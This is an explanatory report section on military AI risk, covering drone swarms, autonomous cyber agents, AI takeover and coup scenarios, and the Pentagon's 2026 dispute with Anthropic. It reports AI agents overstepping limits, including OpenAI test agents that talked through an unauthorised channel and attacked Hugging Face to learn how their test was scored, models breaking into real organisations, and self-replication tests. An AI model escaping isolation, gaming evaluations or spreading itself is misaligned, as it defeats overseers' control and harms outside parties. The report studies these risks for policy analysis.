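A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, mostly in terms of law and human dignity. Maas and colleagues point out that diplomats have said little there about how many people a swarm could kill. They think swarms will probably cause fewer than a million deaths in the near term, because of their cost and limited factory capacity.

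The physicist Anthony Aguirre estimates that a small lethal drone could cost as little as $100. If half the drones fail and delivery doubles the cost, an attack with 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million. Maas and colleagues compare this with nuclear weapons. A North Korean warhead costs an estimated $18 million to $53 million, and an American land-based missile with three warheads costs about $48.5 million. One modern warhead can kill hundreds of thousands of people, so a swarm seems somewhat less cost-effective. A state that can't get nuclear material might still consider one.

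The argument about production seemed stronger. In 2019 the defence information company Jane's expected the world's armed forces to buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next ten years. The civilian market was much larger, at around 5 million drones in 2020, but a global catastrophe would have been possible only if that whole industry had switched to making weapons. Very small drones would be easier to make by the million, but they can't carry much or fly far. Arming each drone more heavily would replace the shortage of drones with a shortage of munitions.

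Maas and colleagues allowed that states expecting to fight an equal might build far more drones than anyone had planned. In 2020 the US Navy was already discussing how to deal with a swarm of up to a million. Alexey Turchin, who studies extinction risks, thought swarms could become a catastrophic risk only if drones became extremely cheap, perhaps under $1 each, defences lagged behind and more advanced AI arrived late. Even then he didn't expect them to threaten human survival.

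### Drone production in 2026

Jane's forecast was much too low. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and is aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* gives independent analysts' lower estimate of roughly 4 million in 2025. Even at that rate, Ukraine built as many drones in about a week as Jane's had expected all the world's armies to buy in a decade.

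Nobody outside these governments has reliable totals, and the estimates for each country are far apart.

| Country | Higher figure | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 10 million a year, according to Zelensky | 5 to 6 million in 2026, according to independent analysts |
| Russia | 7.3 million small attack drones planned for 2026 | 1.2 to 1.8 million a year |
| China | More than 8 million a year possible | About 2 million a year, mostly civilian |
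| United States | At least 1 million wanted over two to three years | About 50,000 a year bought by the Army in 2025 |

Part of the gap for Ukraine may come from counting what factories could make instead of what they do make. TechRadar's *L'Ukraine veut produire jusqu'à 20 millions de drones* describes the 10 million as capacity. Ukrainian officials also have a reason to quote large numbers, since they are asking allies to pay for more. But according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, gave a figure of 8 to 9 million in 2026 for first-person-view drones alone, which are small drones that a pilot steers through a camera.

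Both figures for Russia come from Ukraine. The country's top commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, announced the higher one after a military intelligence briefing, according to Censor.NET's *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones*. The lower one, in TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial*, comes from Ukrainian intelligence. The two estimates may count different things, since a one-year plan for at least four times past output would be surprising.

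The lower Chinese figure is hard to believe, because Chinese companies dominate a civilian market that already sold 5 million drones a year in 2020. The higher one follows from US Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll's statement to Reuters in November 2025 that Ukraine and Russia each made about 4 million drones a year and that China could probably make more than twice as many. Chinese factories also supply many of the motors, batteries and electronics in both sides' drones in Ukraine.

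Driscoll gave the American figures in the same interview. The United States is so far behind that it has turned to Ukraine for help. UA.News mentions an additional Pentagon order for 1,320 attack drones from a Ukrainian company, about as many as Ukraine's factories make in three hours.

The production argument no longer holds in the form Maas and colleagues gave it. Russia and Ukraine went from buying drones by the thousand to building them by the million because a war against a capable enemy required it, a case Maas and colleagues had listed as an exception.

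### Why millions of drones have not killed millions of people

Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that drones had contributed to killing or badly wounding about 167,000 Russian soldiers in 2026, apparently up to July. Nobody can check this figure while the war goes on. If it is right, and if Ukraine built between 2.5 and 5 million drones in those months, that is about 15 to 30 drones for every soldier killed or badly wounded. Many of those drones were for watching the front or attacking vehicles, and Russian jamming stopped others.

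At the same rate, a million deaths and serious injuries would take 15 to 30 million drones. Ukraine hopes to build 20 million a year, so that number is no longer far-fetched. The rate is a poor guide to other situations, because people with no defences would be more vulnerable than soldiers in trenches. But a war like this one kills people along a single front, so it could eventually kill a million without meeting the geographic part of the definition of a global catastrophe.

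Long-range drones can reach much further. UNN's *Russia overfulfilled state order for long-range drones* (2026) reports Syrskyi's estimate that Russia builds more than 400 a day, or about 146,000 a year. These drones have badly damaged Ukraine's power supply, yet United Nations monitors counted about 2,500 civilian deaths in Ukraine in 2025 from weapons of every kind. That count shows that a large drone force does not necessarily cause a large death toll, but it is weak evidence about the worst case because air defences, shelters and Russia's choice of targets all keep deaths down.

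The need for pilots is another limit. Most of these drones need one, and Ukraine flew nearly 357,000 drone missions in April 2026 alone. UNN reports that Russia has 80,000 drone troops and plans to have 165,500 in 2026 and almost 210,000 by 2030. The swarms shown in public are tiny by comparison. An American test used 103 drones, and a Chinese supplier flew 67 together at an air show in 2016. More recently, US officials told The Indian Express that China was developing systems to let dozens of drones coordinate an attack without human input. Light-show companies can fly more than 10,000 drones at once, but those drones follow planned routes and don't face jamming.

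The need for trained pilots is a less reassuring limit than a shortage of factories would be, because better AI would remove it. If one officer could send out 100,000 drones, the number of pilots would no longer matter.

Even if a drone swarm could kill a million people, it is unclear why anyone would use one that way. A nuclear-armed state already has a surer method, and it would have to fear nuclear retaliation whichever weapon it chose. Zachary Kallenborn, who has campaigned to have swarms classed as weapons of mass destruction, thinks they could match the bombs used on Hiroshima and Nagasaki but not most later nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues conclude that armed forces would probably keep their nuclear weapons and acquire swarms as well. They also mention mass repression and genocide as uses that need more research. A government that used drones against its own people would face no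 air defences and have its targets within range, but even an enormous massacre would fall outside the definition of a global catastrophe if it happened in one country.

### Cyber agents that spread

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that researchers have worried about armed robots when they should worry about autonomous cyber weapons. An armed robot that escapes human control still depends on people for fuel, ammunition and repairs, and it stops when these run out. A single rogue robot is therefore closer to an industrial accident than to a catastrophe. Software doesn't depend on people in this way. They define a military cyber agent as a fully autonomous AI system that plans and carries out cyber operations.

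1. States already use cyber operations to threaten electricity, fuel and water supplies, because the prospect of civilian deaths gives them leverage over other governments. They would therefore design military agents to attack these services.
2. Some states would also want an agent that strikes back automatically if an enemy destroys their government, like the Soviet Perimeter system but without nuclear weapons. This would appeal most to small states that can't afford a nuclear arsenal.
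3. Fear of falling behind would lead states to use such agents before testing them properly.
4. An agent might then copy itself to computers in many countries, either because its designers built it that way or because copying helped it do its task.
5. No single shutdown would stop it after that. Defenders would have to find every copy, and they could never be sure that they had.

Dubber and Lazar knew of no evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. They found AI tools that could do every stage of a cyberattack with little or no help, except the last, in which the attacker decides what to do with the access and carries it out. A reliable program for coordinating the whole operation was still only a possibility in 2025. They also conceded that a large model split across distant computers would run slowly. They regarded coordination and speed as engineering problems that well-funded states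 could solve within a few years, long before anyone built a superintelligence.

They use "catastrophic" for smaller disasters than this report does. They take the term from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, at the lower end of the scale. They also don't estimate how many people a rogue agent would kill, so even a reader who accepts all five steps doesn't yet have a reason to expect a million deaths.

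### Objections to the argument

Dubber and Lazar answer three objections. One is that AI agents are too fragile to work for long without supervision, especially against an enemy who feeds them false information. They reply that a machine can understand networks more easily than a battlefield, because computers exchange data in standard formats. In 2017 two simple self-spreading programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused more than $14 billion in damage without any ability to adapt. This is a good answer about spreading but a weaker one about planning, because those programs did crude damage to whatever they reached, and a state that wants to coerce a particular enemy needs more than that.

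Defenders might also notice such a large program copying itself. Dubber and Lazar list several thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that went undetected at the time, and suggest that an agent could keep full copies only where there was spare computing power. But stealing a large file once is easier to hide than running a large model for months on someone else's hardware. Few machines can run a frontier model, and their owners tend to monitor them. This protection will weaken if smaller models become good enough. The best open models, which anyone can download, are less than a year behind the frontier, according to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*.

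They don't expect a ban to work either. A state can't prove that it has no cyber weapons without revealing the software flaws it knows about, which would make those flaws useless as weapons. Code can also leak, as it did when a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The WannaCry and NotPetya malware both used one of those tools.

Other researchers doubt that cyber weapons can do decisive damage. Lennart Maschmeyer argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that an attacker has to trade speed, intensity and control against one another. The attacker is likely to lose control of a fast, destructive operation, while a controlled one takes a long time to prepare. A 2026 article in Small Wars Journal applies a similar view to Anthropic's model Mythos. It predicts constant low-level trouble in military networks and supply systems, "not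 a decisive cyber strike", and an advantage for forces that can keep operating with systems they don't fully trust.

Maschmeyer's argument implies that a government has good reason not to release a weapon it expects to lose control of, since the weapon may damage its own country. That risk didn't stop the makers of NotPetya, which Western governments blame on Russian military intelligence and which also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. An AI agent might also ease the trade-off Maschmeyer describes, because it could do slow preparatory work on thousands of networks at the same time.

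### The NSA and Mythos

Maas and colleagues lacked evidence in 2023 that states were attacking with AI-enabled cyber weapons, but there is some now. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* summarises a Financial Times report that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations. The model could help the agency break into networks in China or Iran. Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use, though it isn't clear whether they took part in live operations.

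In a separate exercise, American intelligence agencies and Anthropic tested Mythos on the government's secure systems. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June 2026 that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA.

An unnamed official gave a more modest account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Mythos had found certain weaknesses within hours, the official said, but that didn't mean it could exploit them that quickly. The Next Web (2026) adds that this was a test, not an outside intrusion, and that nobody claims Mythos compromised a real system. The official's account seems more likely to be accurate because it explains how the senator's could have arisen, since people retelling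 the story could easily change "found a way in" to "broke in". Neither the NSA nor Anthropic would comment.

Anthropic's Mythos models may not be exceptional. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the Trump administration that the models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were asking the government to lift restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. If they are right, any state with access to a comparable model could find and exploit flaws in a similar way, and taking one model away from one agency would change little. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had lost access to Mythos during Anthropic's dispute with the government.

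In every account, people at an agency use a model to find weaknesses faster and presumably decide what to do with them, so none of these systems is yet a military cyber agent in Dubber and Lazar's sense. Finding weaknesses faster also helps defenders. The test on classified systems was part of Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos so that they can repair flaws before an attacker finds them. In earlier tests, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including one that was 27 years old.

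### Agents that left their tests

The best evidence that AI agents can attack real targets without orders comes from civilian companies. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test scored answers.

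The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies, didn't work out that its own agents were probably responsible until the 20th, a week after the attack ended. A military agency might take longer to admit responsibility for such an attack, if it admitted it at all.

Anthropic had similar trouble. The Anadolu Agency reported in July that three of Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. In one incident, a malicious software package from a Mythos model ran on 15 systems.

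These cases greatly weaken the objection that agents are too fragile. They give less support to the claim about copying, on which Dubber and Lazar's argument depends. The Hugging Face agents coordinated, but OpenAI had started them. The package that ran on 15 systems was a program, not a copy of the model that wrote it. A copy of the model would be vastly larger and need special hardware.

Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested the copying ability more directly in *RepliBench* (2025). They gave five models 20 kinds of task that an AI would have to manage to spread by itself, such as obtaining computing power and moving a model's files. On 15 of the 20, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The models had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. Black and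 colleagues concluded that none of the five was a credible threat, but that models were improving quickly. The test is well over a year old and later models are much more capable, so its results can't show what current models would do.

In a more recent test by the institute, reported by The Next Web in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs and tampered with software that other organisations relied on. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were switched off for the test. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 per cent. Although the test was simulated, it resembles the incident in which Mythos tried to slip malicious code into a real public project.

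None of these agents had a military purpose, so the basic ability did not come from armed forces, but armed forces could make it more dangerous. Companies try to train their models not to attack power stations, whereas a military might build an agent to do exactly that. Its designers might also make it hard to remove, since an enemy will try to remove it.

### From a power cut to a million deaths

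The weakest part of Dubber and Lazar's argument is its explanation of how the deaths would occur. Large power failures happen occasionally and kill fewer people than one might fear. In February 2021, a winter storm cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas, many of them for days in freezing weather. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, though some researchers think the real number was several times higher. A million deaths would be about 4,000 times the official toll.

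Deliberate attacks have done even less damage. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 customers in western Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours.

A rogue agent would do more harm if it kept coming back, or if it struck many countries at once so that none could help the others. Hospitals, water treatment and food deliveries depend on electricity, so deaths could climb steeply after the first few weeks of a blackout. How steeply is unknown, because no large modern country has lost power everywhere for months. The agent would also have to beat engineers who can disconnect machines from the network. Dubber and Lazar recommend manual controls, paper records and separated networks, which would also work against ordinary hackers and storms.

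The agent therefore looks like a serious threat to infrastructure, with a small chance of causing a global catastrophe. It would more easily cause one through a war. A government that loses its power grid during a crisis will probably blame its enemy, even if the enemy has lost control of its own weapon and is trying to say so.

### Robot forces and an AI takeover

Large robot forces might matter even if nobody uses them for a massacre, because they give power to whoever controls them. Greenblatt worried in 2024 that a hostile AI could seize such a force. Ruthenis objected that a superintelligence could build its own.

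The objection is right if the AI can make a substitute faster than people can stop it. Suppose people would need three months to notice a takeover attempt and organise against it. If the AI could produce superior weapons in a week, the number of drones armies already had would hardly matter. If it needed two years, it would fail unless it could use something that already existed.

Ruthenis's objection therefore holds for systems far more capable than human engineers, but not for an AI about as capable as the best human experts. Many copies of such an AI could plan very fast, but they would still have to wait for factories, materials and tests unless an army already existed for them to use. A system well below human level couldn't organise a takeover even with weapons, though it could still do harm. No one knows where the boundary lies between "about as capable" and "far beyond". Greenblatt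 and Ruthenis may disagree about robot armies mainly because Greenblatt has systems near expert level in mind and Ruthenis has far more capable ones in mind.

Today's drones would in any case be of little use to an AI that seized them from an army. A small attack drone flies only once, and until a soldier fits its battery, it sits in a crate, out of reach of any network. Dubber and Lazar's point about fuel and repairs applies here too, because the AI would soon need the army's mechanics.

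That dependence is shrinking. Syrskyi said that ground robots already handle more than 60 per cent of supply transport to Ukrainian troops. A robot force would become very useful to a hostile AI if machines also did repairs and recharging, and if the same software controlled much of the force. States could therefore reduce this risk without giving up drones, for instance by keeping units on separate networks and leaving some essential step to people.

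### Coups without soldiers

A person could also misuse a robot army. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that seizing a state has so far required many people to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. Robots that obeyed only one leader would carry out orders that soldiers might refuse or resist. In December 2024, for example, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but many of them moved slowly and avoided using force. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote against martial law, and it was over in about six hours.

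Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that nobody notices until the coup. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack better than everyone else. The secret loyalty is the hardest to guard against, because a single hidden instruction might affect every robot that runs the same software.

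Today's drone forces give little support to this fear. Russia has created a branch with tens of thousands of soldiers to operate its drones, so for now the technology requires more people who could refuse an order. Drones can kill people in a street, but they can't yet do much else that a coup involves, such as searching a building, arresting a minister or running a television station. Even a usurper who didn't need soldiers would need taxes, working ports and some acceptance from the population. The argument concerns a future in which machines can do most of this work, and it becomes stronger with every job that a government hands over to them.

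A coup in one country would not by itself be a global catastrophe, and it might kill very few people. It could count as an existential disaster in Bostrom's sense if the country's lead in AI let its new ruler dominate all other countries and hold power permanently. That would take far more than seizing one capital, and a small state with a robot army would not achieve it.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that military AI refuse to help with a coup, that independent experts check it for hidden loyalties, and that no one person control a large share of a country's robot forces. Commanders may dislike the first recommendation, because a machine that can refuse an illegal order might also wrongly refuse a legal one.

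The risk that people use AI to seize power is also linked to the risk that the AI turns on them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the work argues that anyone who attempts such a coup would have to trust AI systems to seize power, and couldn't easily use people to keep those systems in check. A hostile AI could then keep the power for itself. The commenter also considers the case where the AI seizes the country and hands it over as instructed, which would be some evidence that its makers had succeeded in getting it to follow orders.

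## The Pentagon's AI strategy and its dispute with Anthropic

The argument that military rivalry makes AI developers less careful has so far relied mostly on predictions of how officials would behave. In 2026, the US government's dealings with its AI suppliers provided some direct evidence.

### The January memorandum

On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and set up seven projects with monthly progress reports. One project develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models.

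Three of his orders matter most to the companies that build those models. The armed forces must be able to deploy new models within 30 days of public release, and their ability to do so becomes a primary criterion for future purchases. Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

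Hegseth's view of testing is less clear. He told the department to eliminate "blockers to" several things, including "test and evaluation and certification". He probably saw testing as an obstacle, since the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", but the literal wording could also mean making tests easier to run.

The phrase "AI arms race" appears only once, in a paragraph about designing systems so that the department can replace parts quickly. Hegseth used the word "race" four more times, but never named China or any other opponent. He wrote that commercial innovation was fuelling the race, which suggests that companies set the pace and the armed forces try to keep up. This fits Ruthenis's view that armies don't drive frontier AI.

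The memorandum's clearest statement about safety is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth didn't define alignment, though he probably meant it in the usual sense. He gave no evidence for the comparison and set no limit on how imperfect a system could be. He may well be right about software that drafts letters, where a mistake does little harm, but he stated this as a general rule, so it also covers software that recommends targets, where a mistake could do much more harm.

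### Two limits on Claude

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Defense One (2026). That autumn it asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on military use of Claude.

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but still barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do.

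Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had different reasons for each limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that current models were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. He thought such weapons might one day be critical for national defence, and said the department had not accepted his offer to work with it on making the models more reliable.

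Better models wouldn't resolve his objection to surveillance. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract for "any lawful use" would therefore allow some of what he wanted to prevent. The limits also concern more than near-term harm, because mass surveillance and weapons that need no soldiers would be useful in the kind of coup Davidson and colleagues describe.

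The Pentagon had serious arguments too. Hegseth pointed out that Raytheon doesn't tell the armed forces how to use its missiles, and he objected to unelected executives having a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had proposed requiring the department to call the company for permission whenever it wanted an exception. That would be unworkable in a fast-moving battle. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its two limits.

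### The ban and the first strikes on Iran

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on the 26th, saying the two threats contradicted each other because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

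At 3.47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

The strikes on Iran began hours later. US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in Iran operations (*Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, Bloomberg, 2026). His statement confirms Claude's role in the campaign but not what it did on the first day.

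This was less of a contradiction than it sounds, because Trump had given the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. It also didn't obviously break either of Anthropic's limits, since people approved the targets. On 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost so that troops would not lose them mid-war. Anthropic's limits permitted most of what armed forces do with AI and would not have prevented a mistake like the one at Minab.

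### Removal orders and court rulings

The formal designation in March was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It covered only work on Pentagon contracts, so a contractor could still use Claude for its civilian customers. Former officials, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, objected that the law was meant for companies beholden to foreign adversaries. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes their letter, which calls the law's use against an American company "a profound departure from its intended purpose". In late March a federal court temporarily blocked the government's measures, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026).

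The Pentagon nevertheless kept preparing to remove Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes a 9 July memo in which the Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors to find every Anthropic product in their systems and remove it by 1 September. This was difficult because software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that a program relies on Claude.

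Within about a month, the Air Force told contractors that they didn't have to remove anything for now. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a reprint of a New York Times article, quotes a Pentagon official who called the reversal temporary and said the wider ban was absolute. Meanwhile, the NSA was still testing Mythos.

Two courts then reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael. He had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, then emailed Amodei two days later that they were "very close" to a deal. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

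On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that, in the majority's view, this statute doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions.

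The evidence for that fear was thin. Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but they were using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version once it was in use. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

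In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

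That same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for war. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he also complained that the company forbade battlefield management and weapons development. That goes well beyond the two limits in Judge Lin's account. As December approached, the ban on Claude in Pentagon work was still in force and the appeal was undecided.

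Wiblin's fear that the designation could destroy Anthropic had not come true by then. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the maximum value of its 2025 Pentagon agreement, so the contract gave the government little financial leverage. The threat to Anthropic's business with other companies was much more serious.

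### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had sided with Anthropic in a television interview and suggested that most of the field shared Anthropic's limits, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Altman said OpenAI's agreement included a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and "human responsibility for the use of force", DW reported. On 2 March he said the company had rushed the deal. OpenAI and the Pentagon then amended it, ostensibly to add limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*.

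Human responsibility is a weaker condition than human approval of each attack. An officer who switches on an autonomous weapon can be responsible for what it does, and Pentagon policy allows such weapons if commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Altman also said the department already reflected his principles in law and policy. If the agreement only repeats existing rules, it would not stop the legal surveillance that worried Amodei, and it might weaken if the rules changed. This could be why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms and not Anthropic's, but Judge Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic, which could also explain the difference.

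Less is known about the terms that Google and xAI accepted. In *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, Annett and Giordano mention plans to put xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks. An official told The New York Times that the Pentagon had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. By August, officials said, other models had replaced Claude on nearly all the military systems that had used it. Anthropic's refusal therefore had little lasting effect on what the Pentagon could do with AI.

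### Limits on use, control research and delayed releases

A company can refuse certain uses of its models, do research on keeping AI under control, or delay a model it considers unsafe. Military pressure can affect one of these without affecting the others, though people often treat them all as "safety".

The dispute clearly affected limits on how the military can use AI. Hegseth made "any lawful use" a standard contract term and punished the company that refused it. Anthropic kept its limits but lost its military customer, and other suppliers now know what might happen to them if they refuse too.

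There is much less sign of an effect on research into controlling AI. The Pentagon's demands concerned the contract, and it didn't ask Anthropic to stop studying how models go wrong. But the appeals ruling could change developers' incentives. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the majority treated Anthropic's ability to build in restrictions as a reason to exclude it. A company that wants military contracts now has a reason to make its models refuse less, which would conflict with Davidson and colleagues' advice that military AI should refuse to help with a coup.

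Military use had reduced what Anthropic could monitor before the dispute began. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. According to Judge Lin's order, the government version only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. On classified networks, the company therefore depends on the government to report misbehaviour.

In a separate decision in February 2026, Anthropic became less willing to delay its models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version, in effect from 24 February, dropped this promise for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability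 to do safety research at the frontier. It also said that governments had been slow to act and that some of the strongest safeguards were beyond what one company could provide.

The new policy took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, but the timing doesn't show that the Pentagon caused the change. Anthropic's stated reasons were about other developers, and the emails Judge Lin describes were about limits on use. That week Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but refused to give up its contractual limits, so a company's firmness about how customers use its models is a poor guide to whether it will delay a model.

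In May 2026 Trump scrapped a draft order that would have required developers to submit new models for a safety review before release. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, his former AI adviser David Sacks and others had convinced him that a 90-day review would give Chinese competitors an advantage. This is better evidence for the indirect channel than the Anthropic dispute, because fear of a rival stopped a measure that could have delayed unsafe models.

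The government partly reversed itself after seeing how well Mythos could find weaknesses in software. In August it told the largest developers that it would review new models to make sure they couldn't help make biological weapons or break into classified systems. This revived, for national security reasons, a check that had been blocked three months earlier because of worry about China. But the review exempted open models, many of them Chinese, and its stated purpose was to prevent people from misusing AI, not to keep AI under human control.

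### Whether talk of a race lowers safety standards

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that talk of an AI arms race leads to lower safety thresholds for AI than for other dangerous technologies. Engineers who design a nuclear plant must show that it meets an agreed level of tolerable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and some organisations worried about extinction have replaced such methods with vaguer ideas of safety, which makes it easier to put unreliable models into military systems.

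The American armed forces have such methods themselves. Their system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, ranks each hazard by how bad it would be and how likely it is. On its sample scale, a hazard counts as "improbable" only if its chance of occurring is below one in a million, and an improbable hazard that could kill someone still counts as a medium risk.

Language models would have difficulty meeting a threshold like that. Suppose the military allowed one dangerous error per million uses of a targeting model. To be 95 per cent confident that a model met this standard, testers would need about three million realistic trials without a dangerous error. Finishing within Hegseth's 30 days would require 100,000 trials a day. A looser threshold might be acceptable where an officer carefully checks every answer, but Hegseth's memorandum doesn't include one.

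The memorandum strongly supports Khlaaf and Myers West's claim about how talk of an AI race affects what officials say, because Hegseth gave the race as his reason for accepting more risk. It is weaker evidence about what the armed forces do, because statutory testing requirements still apply and a strategy memorandum may change less in practice than its language suggests. A record of what the Barrier Removal Board has waived would be much better evidence.

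Anthropic also uses the language of rivalry. Amodei began his refusal by describing the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat autocratic adversaries. He considered Claude too unreliable to attack targets by itself but accepted its use in intelligence analysis and operational planning. That unreliability can still get people killed if officers approve a machine's recommendations in 20 seconds, as one did in Gaza.

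### Military demand as a source of safety work

Armed forces also have reasons to want safer AI than ordinary customers do. Unreliable equipment gets soldiers killed, and enemies will look for ways to break into it. In the 2010s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for software that engineers could mathematically prove was secure against certain attacks. It gave hackers six weeks and access to part of the computer network on an unmanned helicopter, but they couldn't break into the protected systems. DARPA later funded research on explaining the decisions of machine-learning systems, which is useful well beyond the military.

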